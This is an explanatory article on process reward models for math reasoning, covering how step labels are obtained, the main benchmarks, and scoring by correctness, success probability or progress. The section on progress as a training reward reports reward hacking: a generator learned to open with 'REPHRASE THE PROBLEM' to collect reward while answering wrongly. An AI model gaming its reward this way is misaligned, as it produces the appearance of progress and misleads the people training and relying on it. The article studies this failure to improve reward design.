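# Process reward models as verifiers for search and for selecting training data

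## What a process reward model is and what it is used for

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's solution. Earlier scoring models learned from final answers alone and gave each solution a single score. Researchers use step scores to steer or filter what a language model writes while it answers a question, and to choose which of its solutions to have people label or to include in a training set. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also lists PRMs for code, translation, robotics and web-browsing agents.

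### Solutions written in steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. It does much better on problems with several steps if it writes out its working. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote the working first and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. But a mistake in one step can make all the later steps wrong.

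The generator is the language model that writes the solutions. A step is one unit of a solution, usually a line or a paragraph, and a prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far. Step boundaries depend partly on formatting. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned its generator to put each step on its own line. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used another language model to re-divide the solutions it collected, because some generators broke their text into fragments and others put several inferences in one step.

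Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling with a short algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a generator writes this:

1. Let the numerator be x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
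6. Subtracting 5x from both sides gives 0 = x − 7.
7. The numerator is 7.

Step 5 is wrong. Twice 7 is 14, so the line should read 5x = 6x − 14. The algebra in steps 6 and 7 is correct, but it starts from the incorrect equation in step 5.

### Outcome and process reward models

A verifier is any model that judges solutions or parts of them. The simpler kind is the outcome reward model (ORM). To train one, researchers sample many solutions, use a program to check each final answer against the known one, and train the model to predict "right" or "wrong" for the whole solution. No one has to read the working. The solution above would enter the training set labelled "wrong", with nothing to show that the error is in step 5. The ORM has to learn from thousands of such cases what makes solutions wrong. Lightman and colleagues point out that this is hardest on hard problems, because most sampled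 solutions contain an error somewhere and one more "wrong" label adds little information.

Outcome labels can also be misleading. Suppose a generator mistakenly writes 5x = 6x − 7, then makes a second mistake and concludes that x = 14, which happens to be the right answer. The program marks the solution as right, and the ORM learns to give a high score to a solution with two mistakes.

A PRM learns from labels on individual steps, which come from human annotators or automatic procedures. After each step, it outputs a score for that step, given the prefix. In the example, a good PRM would give high scores to steps 1 to 4, say above 0.9, and a score near zero to step 5. Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, so a single very low score gives the whole solution a low score.

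Steps 6 and 7 are harder to score. Step 6 follows from step 5, but step 5 is wrong. Zheng and colleagues give a similar case, in which a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then applies valid rules to the wrong value. Reasonable annotators could label such steps either way. Annotators usually avoid this problem by labelling only up to the first wrong step. In the example, they would label steps 1 to 4 correct and step 5 wrong, and leave steps 6 and 7 unlabelled.

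Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It makes the comparison between PRMs and ORMs fairer, because both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. It also limits the extra work for annotators, who without an answer key must find a mistake anyway to call a solution wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a variant in which annotators marked the first major mistake and every step from there on counted as incorrect, so each label covers all the steps so far. Under either rule, the scores a PRM gives after the first error are little help in judging whether each later step is correct on its own.

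### Steering generation and choosing data

A generator that samples with some randomness writes a different solution each time, so a verifier can choose among them. Majority voting, the simplest way to use this variety, needs no verifier. It samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N samples N complete solutions and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Both methods fail on a problem where every sample is wrong, so their accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is right. Accuracy can be well below coverage. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.2% coverage and 71.8% accuracy for majority voting, with eight solutions sampled per problem on a set of competition problems.

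An ORM is enough for best-of-N, but a PRM can also be used before a solution is finished, because it can score a prefix. In beam search, for instance, the generator extends several prefixes by one step, the PRM scores the results, and only the best few are kept for the next step. Another way to estimate how promising a prefix is would be to sample completions from it, called rollouts, and measure the share that reach the right answer. Rollouts are slow and need a known answer to check against, so a new problem requires a trained PRM instead.

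The other use of a PRM is selecting data. Generators produce many solutions and expert labels are expensive, so researchers can use the PRM's scores to choose which solutions a human should read. They can also use the scores to choose which solutions are good enough to train the generator on.

How useful a PRM is for either purpose depends on where its scores are wrong. Lightman and colleagues print a solution containing an error that their PRM missed. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's, and the question is how likely it is that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly counts 30 possible outcomes and notes that the exchanged balls must be the same colour, but it counts only five ways for this to happen, one for each colour. There are ten,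 because Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either. The probability is therefore 1/3, but the solution gives 1/6.

A solution that the PRM rates highly despite a wrong final answer does more harm in best-of-N than its rarity would suggest. Best-of-N keeps the top-scored sample, so it favors solutions the PRM overrates, and a larger N makes it more likely that the samples include one. The same solution is useful for a human annotator to label, because at least one of its step scores must be wrong and the label will show which. Labeling a solution whose error the PRM already catches would teach it much less. If the scores are used to choose training data for the generator, the overrated solution enters the training set with its error. In all of these roles, the PRM's errors on the solutions it rates highest matter far more than its errors elsewhere, so its average accuracy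 over all steps is a weak guide to its usefulness.

### Origins

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI established the approach of training a verifier on final-answer labels, sampling many solutions to each problem and returning the one with the top score. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process labels on a language task, using human step labels on 1,560 solutions. They were partly motivated by safety and education, because filtering on final answers doesn't catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning that would teach a student something false. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder problems and released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. They used PRMs both to select the best of N solutions and, with earlier versions of the model, to help choose which solutions to label.

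### The tests

Papers on process reward models often use the same four test sets. Two measure whether a system gets problems right, and two measure whether a verifier can find mistakes.

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built for their verifier work, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), is harder. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with answers that a program can check by exact match. Many papers use only a 500-problem subset, MATH-500. Lightman and colleagues created this subset when they ran short of training problems, moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set, and kept a random 500 for evaluation. Anyone who trains on PRM800K and then tests on the full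 MATH test set is therefore testing partly on training problems.

GSM8K and MATH are now easy for leading models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists MATH-500 among the older benchmarks that no longer separate the strongest models well, and notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that on 29 of them the top models' scores were so close that the benchmark barely separated them. Harder competition problems have also become less useful for separating top models, and Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, replaced them in their active tests with questions from new research papers. Absolute scores on GSM8K and MATH therefore don't measure what AI can do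 today, but the two sets can still serve to compare verifiers. If two verifiers choose among the same samples from the same modest generator, the difference in final accuracy comes from the verifiers.

ProcessBench directly tests how well a model finds errors. It contains 3,400 solutions, generated by twelve models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model being tested must identify the earliest wrong step or declare every step correct. In the algebra example, only "step 5" earns credit. A PRM's answer is the first step whose score falls below some threshold. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics labeled the solutions. Zheng and colleagues required three of up to five annotators to agree on each solution and discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement, so the hardest cases to judge are probably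 under-represented.

The headline score combines two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on flawless ones, through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on flawless) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on flawless)

The harmonic mean punishes imbalance. A model that declares everything correct scores 100% on flawless solutions, 0% on flawed ones, and an F1 of 0. With accuracies of 90% and 30% the ordinary average would be 60%, and F1 is 45%. (Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different quantity.)

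The annotations also show how often outcome labels mislead. Annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with a correct final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This share rose with problem difficulty for every generator in the set. The generators were open models from 2024, and stronger ones may well do better.

PRMBench tests finer distinctions. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain specified types of error, which gave 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. The nine categories fall under three headings. Simplicity covers redundant and circular steps. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they do not apply, and confident errors. Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtle traps, and also checks whether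 a PRM accepts several correct solutions to one problem. The overall score, PRMScore, combines an F1 for spotting wrong steps with an F1 for recognising correct ones. Here F1 has its ordinary meaning and is calculated over steps.

PRMBench counts a redundant step as an error even when the mathematics is sound, so a PRM can lose marks for approving a step that would never lead to a wrong answer. Its problems come from PRM800K, which gives PRMs trained on that data an unfair advantage. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves all such models out of its PRMBench comparison. ProcessBench has a milder form of the same problem because some of its questions also occur in PRM800K. Zheng and colleagues removed those questions from the training data before they trained a PRM of their own.

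## What a step score measures: correctness, chance of success or progress

Two PRMs can give the same step very different scores without either being wrong, because researchers use the name for models that predict different things. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes this ambiguity in a footnote. Some researchers mean a model that judges whether a step is correct, and others mean one that estimates how likely the solution is to reach the right answer. Still others mean one that scores how much a step changes that estimate. The three quantities agree on most steps, but a PRM that predicts one well can predict the others poorly.

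### Three quantities

A correctness score is the probability that a step is true and follows from what came before. It doesn't depend on which model wrote the step or which model will continue from it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels whole prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix counts as correct if it contains no error, so a wrong prefix stays wrong however the solution continues. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, also estimates the probability that a prefix is correct.

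Success probability looks forward. Reinforcement learning researchers call it value and write it V:

V(prefix) = the probability that a named model, continuing from the prefix, reaches the right answer

V is defined for a particular model because the same prefix might have V = 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) interprets step scores this way because a PRM that scores a prefix during generation has no access to later steps, so its score describes the state of the solution so far.

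Progress, also called advantage, is the change in V that a step brings about:

progress of a step = V(prefix with the step) − V(prefix without it)

In the algebra example, suppose the generator has a V of 0.80 after the four correct steps and 0.25 after it writes 5x = 6x − 7 (both numbers are invented). The mistaken step then has progress of −0.55. V stays above zero because the generator sometimes corrects the mistake.

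Sampling rollouts estimates V directly, but training an outcome-supervised value model takes less compute because it needs only finished solutions. The model learns from the same labels as an ORM, but researchers copy each solution's label onto every step, so the model makes a prediction at each one. It can learn the chance of success from these labels, even though all four correct steps in the algebra example would be labelled "wrong". If 100 sampled solutions pass through much the same prefix and 30 of them end in the right answer, the prediction with the smallest squared error for that prefix is 0.30, which is the generator's success probability there.

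*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) points out that guiding a search with either kind of model relies on an assumption. For a value model, the assumption is that taking the most promising step each time leads to the right answer, and for a correctness model, it is that a series of correct steps does.

### Hard cases

A person checking a proof wants to know whether each line is correct, while a person running a search wants to know which prefixes deserve more computation. The table gives invented numbers for steps on which the two would often decide differently. V is the generator's in every row except the last.

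| Step | Correct? | V before and after | Progress | Proof-checker's decision | Searcher's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True but useless remark | Yes | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0 | Accept | Give no credit |
| Mistake that the generator often notices | No | 0.80 → 0.50 | −0.30 | Reject | Prefer other prefixes, if any are better |
| Correction of that mistake | Yes, but an earlier line is wrong | 0.50 → 0.80 | +0.30 | Accept, if it clearly withdraws the mistake | Keep |
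| Sound step towards a calculation the generator usually gets wrong | Yes | 0.40 → 0.05 | −0.35 | Accept | Drop |
| Mistake, with V measured on a very strong model | No | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0 | Reject | Depends on the searcher's own generator |

The useless remark gets full marks for correctness, which suits the proof-checker. Its success probability of 0.60 comes entirely from the steps before it. Only the progress score shows the searcher that this step achieved nothing. But a remark that looks useless to a person may still help a language model. If restating the problem makes the generator more likely to solve it, V rises and the restatement has positive progress.

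If every prefix after a mistake also counts as wrong, a correctness score stays low even after the generator has corrected the mistake and reached the right answer. Success probability recovers to 0.80, as the searcher would want. Total progress also accounts for the correction, since −0.30 and +0.30 cancel. But a searcher who ranked prefixes only by the progress of the latest step would prefer this correction (+0.30) to a good ordinary step that took another prefix from 0.80 to 0.85 (+0.05), because progress doesn't measure how good the prefix was before the step.

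Suppose a geometry problem has a short solution by symmetry and a long one with coordinates. Introducing coordinates is a sound step, so the proof-checker would accept it, but this generator makes a mistake in the long calculation 19 times out of 20. The searcher should drop the prefix, because the step scores low on both success probability and progress. With a better generator, the same step might be a good one. A value model can therefore go out of date when the generator changes, unlike a correctness score.

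In the last row, the strong model's V is 0.99 after both a sound step and a mistake, because it can solve the problem from either prefix. V and progress therefore can't distinguish the two steps, but correctness can. The strong model's success also doesn't show whether a weaker generator could recover from the mistake.

### Correctness against success probability

The best argument for scoring correctness is that it catches bad reasoning even when the answer is right. Success probability, like outcome labels, can't do this reliably. The algebra solution with two mistakes still arrives at 14, so it ends with V = 1. Lightman and colleagues regard such false positives as the main weakness of final-answer labels, although they think the MATH dataset arguably overstates the problem. Correctness is what matters for tutoring and for any proof that someone will build on.

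Success probability is the right score for search when a particular generator will continue from the prefix, because it measures that generator's chance of reaching the correct answer. It also remains well defined after the first mistake, and estimating it requires known answers but no judgement of individual steps.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, trained a correctness model and a success-probability model from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They trained the correctness model on PRM800K, where annotators could mark a step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step had to move the solution forward, but they counted neutral steps as correct too, so the labels mainly separated correct steps from incorrect ones. They trained the success-probability model on Math-Shepherd, whose step labels come from rollouts.

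| Test | Correctness model | Success-probability model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench, average F1 | 57.5 | 25.3 |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K part | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH part | 51.0 | 4.1 |
| Best-of-64 on MATH-500, Mistral generator | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Best-of-64 on MATH-500, DeepSeekMath generator | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| Best-of-64 on MATH-500, Qwen generator | 80.8% | 82.0% |

The success-probability model was almost useless for locating mistakes in Olympiad problems, yet for two of the three generators it chose finished solutions about as well as the correctness model did. A low ProcessBench score is therefore weak evidence that a value model will select solutions badly. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the definition, because people labelled one set of solutions and an automatic procedure labelled a different set. Wu and colleagues also used a fixed threshold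 of 0.5 to turn scores into verdicts. A success probability above 0.5 means that the generator will probably reach a correct answer, which it can do even after a wrong step.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents two case studies and warns that a model trained to rank steps, with only indirect supervision from the final outcome, may keep giving high scores after a fatal error. The two examples were chosen to illustrate a competing method, so they can't show how common this is.

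### Progress in search

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for scoring progress with an example of a beam search that keeps two prefixes. The first prefix has V = 0.60, and its three candidate next steps lead to 0.70, 0.55 or 0.50. The second has V = 0.30, and its candidates lead to 0.50, 0.35 or 0.25. A search that ranks by V keeps 0.70 and 0.55, both from the first prefix, even though the step to 0.55 lowers V. A search that ranks by progress keeps the steps from 0.60 to 0.70 and from 0.30 to 0.50, so the beam retains one descendant of each prefix.

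Choosing by progress isn't obviously better. Suppose the V estimates are exact, the search stops here, and the generator finishes both prefixes independently. The pair chosen by V then has an 86.5% chance of producing at least one right answer, and the pair chosen by progress has an 85% chance. The argument for progress therefore depends on what happens in a longer search. Two prefixes with the same parent may well share a hidden flaw, and a beam full of closely related prefixes is less likely to lead to new approaches. Setlur and colleagues describe the tradeoff as one between exploiting prefixes already known to be good and exploring others.

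Their method accordingly keeps success probability and adds progress to it:

score of a step = V(prefix with the step), for the generator + α × progress of the step, for the prover

The prover is a second model used only to measure progress, and α sets the weight given to that progress. Setlur and colleagues call a model trained to predict this progress a process advantage verifier (PAV).

### Progress as a training reward

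The advantage of progress is clearer in reinforcement learning, where a generator writes many solutions and an algorithm changes it to earn more reward. Suppose each step earns its success probability. A generator at V = 0.60 can then collect another 0.60 by adding a sentence that does nothing, and another 0.60 by adding a second. If each step earns its progress instead, the intermediate values cancel in the total:

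(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

V₀ depends only on the problem and the prover. Vₙ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the generator can raise its total only by getting more answers right.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a general version of this. If training rewards exact progress, measured under any model, the generator that earns the most reward is also the best one for the original task. They also constructed a task, scored from 0 to 1, on which rewarding the probability of success produces a generator that scores at least 1/3 below the best possible. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states more broadly, for language-model agents, that step rewards are safe when every action that is best for the total step reward is also best for the final outcome. A reward built from differences in this way preserves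 the best actions.

Setlur and colleagues saw the failure in practice when they rewarded success probability under a strong prover. The trained generator began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that earns reward because the prover can succeed after it. Asked how many ways a club can choose 4 of its 25 members, the generator restated the problem, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. When they rewarded the generator's own initial success probability instead, training reward rose but test accuracy fell.

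The theorem concerns only the best generator that training could reach, and training might take very long to reach it. A learned PRM also estimates progress with error, and Jia and colleagues' bound on the loss grows with that error and with the number of steps. The same paper proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes alone needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. Rewarding progress can make training faster, but this theory does not show that it is necessary.

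### Why the prover should be a different model

Measuring progress by the change in the generator's own chance of success, V, adds nothing in reinforcement learning. The standard update already compares how well the generator does after a step with how well it does on average from the same point, so rewarding this progress leads to the same update as rewarding final answers alone. In search, the measure is uninformative when the generator is weak. If the generator almost never solves a problem, V is near zero before and after every step, so measured progress is also near zero.

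A very weak prover fails for the same reason, since it can't finish from good prefixes or bad ones. A very strong prover fails because it succeeds from almost any prefix. Setlur and colleagues observed that strong provers tend not to use the generator's partial solution and instead solve the problem a different way. They tried discounting the strong prover's success according to the number of steps it still needed, but this did worse than an ordinary weak prover because the strong one needed about as many steps from any prefix.

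Best-of-K gives a convenient way to vary a prover's strength. If a generator succeeds from a prefix with probability p, then sampling K completions and picking a right one whenever it exists succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Take two candidate steps, one leading to p = 0.05 and the other to p = 0.15:

| Prover | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
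| One sample | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Best-of-32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A moderately stronger prover makes the difference between the steps easier to see, and a very strong one hides it again.

Setlur and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how much one small training update improves the generator. The bound is proportional to the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the prover's progress across the steps the generator might take next, which is large when the prover separates good steps from bad. The second is the average product of the prover's progress and the generator's, which becomes negative when the steps that help one model tend to hurt the other. The prover's strength doesn't appear in the bound, so a prover weaker than the generator can still help, provided its progress differs enough between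 the generator's steps and doesn't conflict too much with the generator's progress.

One test of this used a toy task in which a small network had to produce a sequence containing a hidden string of numbers. Training on final success alone took more than 10,000 iterations. Also rewarding progress, measured under a well-chosen prover, brought the network to perfect accuracy in under 1,000. Only provers in a middle range of strength helped.

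### How much progress helped

Setlur and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. For the main search experiments, they used best-of-4 sampling from the generator as the prover. They set α to 0.5 for the two smaller generators and 0.2 for the largest, ran beam search with the combined score, and used an ORM to select among the finished solutions.

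Beam search with this score was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. According to the paper's plots, it matched the ORM's best-of-128 accuracy with 5 times less computation for the 2B generator, 2 times less for the 9B and 1.5 times less for the 27B. One passage in the text instead gives factors of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest. This comparison changes both the score and the search method, so it can't show what progress contributed. In a better test, beam search with the progress score was 8 times more compute-efficient than beam search that scored prefixes by the 9B generator's success probability alone.

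The effect of changing the prover roughly matched the theory. For the 2B generator, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 27B generator did better with the weaker 9B prover than with the 27B prover.

In reinforcement learning, adding the progress term to the outcome reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 to about 25.8% for the 2B generator and about 55.7% for the 9B. The paper's main text reports a gain of more than 7% over outcome rewards alone for both models, but its appendix reports 6% for the 9B. With the progress term, the 2B generator matched the outcome-only result in a sixth as many training iterations, and the 9B in a fifth as many. The weak 2B model was the best prover for both generators.

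Rewarding progress also kept the generator's solutions varied. When Setlur and colleagues drew 64 or more samples per problem, the 2B generator trained on outcomes alone had lower coverage than before reinforcement learning. The generator trained with progress rewards had higher coverage than the outcome-only one at every sample size up to 128. This is likely because outcome rewards penalise every step of a failed solution equally, while progress rewards can still credit its good early steps.

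Setlur and colleagues estimate that training a PAV takes about ten times as much compute as training an ORM, because a PAV needs accurate labels for every step. They report that the reinforcement learning run itself took less compute, with 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for the 2B model against 5.9 × 10¹⁸ with outcome rewards. They leave open how to choose a good prover automatically as the generator improves. The results come from one family of fairly small 2024 models on one mathematics dataset, so the general argument about middling provers seems more likely to hold for other models and datasets than the size of the gains.

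Progress is also a less direct signal of error than correctness. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes a method that judges a step by how much a reward model's score changes across it. A sharp fall often marks a mistake, but a correct step towards a long calculation also causes a sharp fall, and a mistake that the prover easily repairs does not.

### Combining correctness and success probability

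Wu and colleagues found that their correctness model and success-probability model tended to fail on different solutions. Each model often gave a score near zero to wrong solutions that the other picked. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81 across all solutions from the Mistral generator, but only 0.39 among the wrong ones. Multiplying the scores raised the ProcessBench average to 63.0. It also gave better best-of-64 accuracy than either score alone for all three generators, with gains of 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points. With the strongest generator, however, majority voting was more accurate (84.0%) than the product (82.4%).

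Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, found that on PRMBench their correctness model detected errors better in early steps and their value model detected them better in late ones. It makes sense that value models do worse early on, because most of the solution is still unwritten. Setlur and colleagues likewise found that predictions of the final outcome became more accurate as a solution went on. It is less clear why correctness models get worse in late steps, but it may be because a late step depends on more earlier lines, so the model has more to check.

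Chen and colleagues' model, BiRM, has one output for correctness and another for success probability, and adds them with a weight β:

score of a prefix = combined correctness of its steps + β × V(prefix)

The design borrows from A*, a classic algorithm for finding shortest paths, which ranks a partial path by its length so far plus the estimated length of the rest. The analogy is loose because the distance already covered is part of a path's total length, whereas a mathematics problem with a checked answer is scored only on that answer. An exact V would already account for how past mistakes affect the answer, so adding correctness can improve final accuracy only because learned estimates of V are imperfect. Where the reasoning itself must be sound, correctness would be worth adding even to an exact V.

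They tested best-of-N with generators built on three base models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with 512 samples per problem. Gaokao2023 is a set of Chinese college entrance exam problems, which the verifiers had not trained on.

| Method | MATH-500 | Gaokao2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 57.6% | 45.2% |
| Correctness model | 58.4% | 47.3% |
| Value model (Math-Shepherd method) | 60.4% | 46.5% |
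| BiRM | 63.4% | 50.4% |

BiRM had the highest average for all three base models, 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points above the next-best method. In beam search with 100 samples on MATH-500, it beat the correctness model by 3.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.8 with Qwen2.5-7B. The beam-search comparison didn't include a value model on its own, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining two scores and how much from looking ahead.

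The value half is useful even without labels estimated from rollouts. With Qwen2.5-7B and 128 samples on MATH-500, BiRM reached 62.4% when its value labels were the shares of successful rollouts, and 61.8% when Chen and colleagues used the final outcome as the label for every step. The correctness model alone reached 60.3%. They also applied the same sum to existing open-source reward models, where the gain was smaller. In one test with 256 samples, the combination scored 57.8% and the PRM alone 56.6%.

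## Where the step labels come from

A PRM learns to predict its labels, errors included. Human annotators can judge each step directly, but they are slow and expensive. Rollouts need no annotators, but they measure a model's success probability, which researchers often use as a stand-in for correctness. A strong language model can also judge the steps. Some methods use no step labels and infer step scores from final answers.

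### Human labels

To build PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step was reasonable, correct and easy to check. A positive step also had to move the solution forward. Every other step was negative, so annotators could reject a true statement because it made no sense in context or relied on a calculation that was hard to verify. The paper's main text describes neutral marks slightly differently, as a way to handle ambiguous steps such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The neutral mark let the researchers decide later how to count these steps. Their PRM selected solutions best when they counted neutral steps as correct.

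Annotators saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

In the first phase, annotators labelled several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were wrong. This worked badly. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, and the phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, annotators read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. They mostly saw solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM rated highly, so only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase ended in a right answer. Even so, 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because annotators also labelled the correct steps before a solution's first mistake.

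Before joining the second phase, each annotator labelled 30 test problems and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling, and removed annotators whose work got much worse. The full dataset has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Training used the 800,000 labels that remained after the researchers dropped the quality-control labels and the steps that annotators could not finish.

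These labels measure correctness directly, but annotators still miss things and judge some steps differently. The 75% threshold admitted people who disagreed with the researchers on up to a quarter of the test questions. Experts disagree too, and ProcessBench discarded some solutions for that reason.

Stopping at the first mistake also gives training a simple objective. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* writes it as the log of the probability that the PRM assigns to the labelled position of the first mistake, step j:

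log-likelihood = log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log sⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − sⱼ)

Here sₜ is the PRM's probability that step t is correct. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to each of the first four steps of the algebra example and 0.10 to the mistaken fifth step. The probability of the labelled position is then 0.95⁴ × 0.90, or about 0.73, and training raises it towards 1. Steps 6 and 7 do not appear in the formula, so the PRM is not trained on them. For a flawless solution, the objective is the sum of log sₜ over all the steps.

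### Labels from rollouts

Estimating a quantity by random sampling is known as the Monte Carlo method, so papers often call labels from rollouts Monte Carlo labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and measured it in four stages:

1. A generator writes a solution to a problem with a known answer.
2. For each step, a model called the completer receives the prefix ending in that step and finishes the solution several times.
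3. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
4. The step gets a hard label or a soft label. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 if none is. The soft label is the share that are right.

If three of eight completions are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

The researchers sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, and removed duplicates. A 7B completer then finished the solution from each step eight times. This gave about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained on hard labels for convenience, since an ordinary language model can learn to output one of two special tokens.

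Labeling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 completions, and most of those that start from an early step are nearly as long as the solution itself. Even so, Wang and colleagues put the cost of this computation well below that of human annotation.

Math-Shepherd checked its label quality on 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps. With a 70B completer and four rollouts per step, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. With more rollouts, the hard labels agreed less often, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with a reference solution, reached about 75% at best. A larger completer gave better labels, and a completer that had not been trained on the questions gave clearly worse ones. The 86% comes from a small sample of easy problems and probably overstates label quality on hard ones.

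### Why rollouts mislabel steps

Suppose a generator takes a correct step on a hard problem, and the completer reaches the right answer from there 10% of the time. All eight rollouts fail with probability

(1 − 0.10)⁸ = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so the hard label is wrongly negative 43% of the time. The errors add up over a solution. If four correct steps in a row each leave the completer with a 10% chance, all four get the right label with probability 0.57⁴, or about 0.11. In the other 89% of cases, the labels put the first mistake at a step that is correct.

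The opposite error occurs when the completer repairs a mistake. In the algebra example, the invented success probability after the mistaken step 5 was 0.25. At least one of eight rollouts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 0.90, and step 5 gets a positive label. If the success probability falls to 0.05 after step 6, because the completer now has to go back two lines to find the mistake, all eight rollouts from there fail 66% of the time. The first negative label then falls on step 5 in 10% of cases and on step 6 in about 60%. In the remaining 30%, it falls on step 7 or no step gets a negative label.

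More rollouts reduce one of these errors and increase the other. The table compares a correct step from which the completer succeeds 10% of the time with a mistake that it repairs 3% of the time.

| Rollouts | Correct step gets a negative label | Mistake gets a positive label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 66% | 11% |
| 8 | 43% | 22% |
| 16 | 19% | 39% |
| 32 | 3% | 62% |

On easy problems the completer nearly always succeeds after a correct step, so extra rollouts mainly add false positives. This is probably why agreement in the GSM8K check peaked at four rollouts. Soft labels avoid this problem because more rollouts make the estimate of success probability more accurate. But if a correct step and a mistake both have a success probability of 10%, no number of rollouts can distinguish them.

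Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are especially hard to label this way, because a completer that starts near the end will usually reach the same answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on 521 such solutions from ProcessBench. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the first wrong step in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K.

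Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, also tried requiring more than one successful rollout for a positive label. Results got worse as they raised the required share of successful rollouts from 1/8 to 7/8. A stricter rule catches more mistakes that the rollouts later correct, but it also rejects more correct steps on hard problems, and the second effect evidently mattered more.

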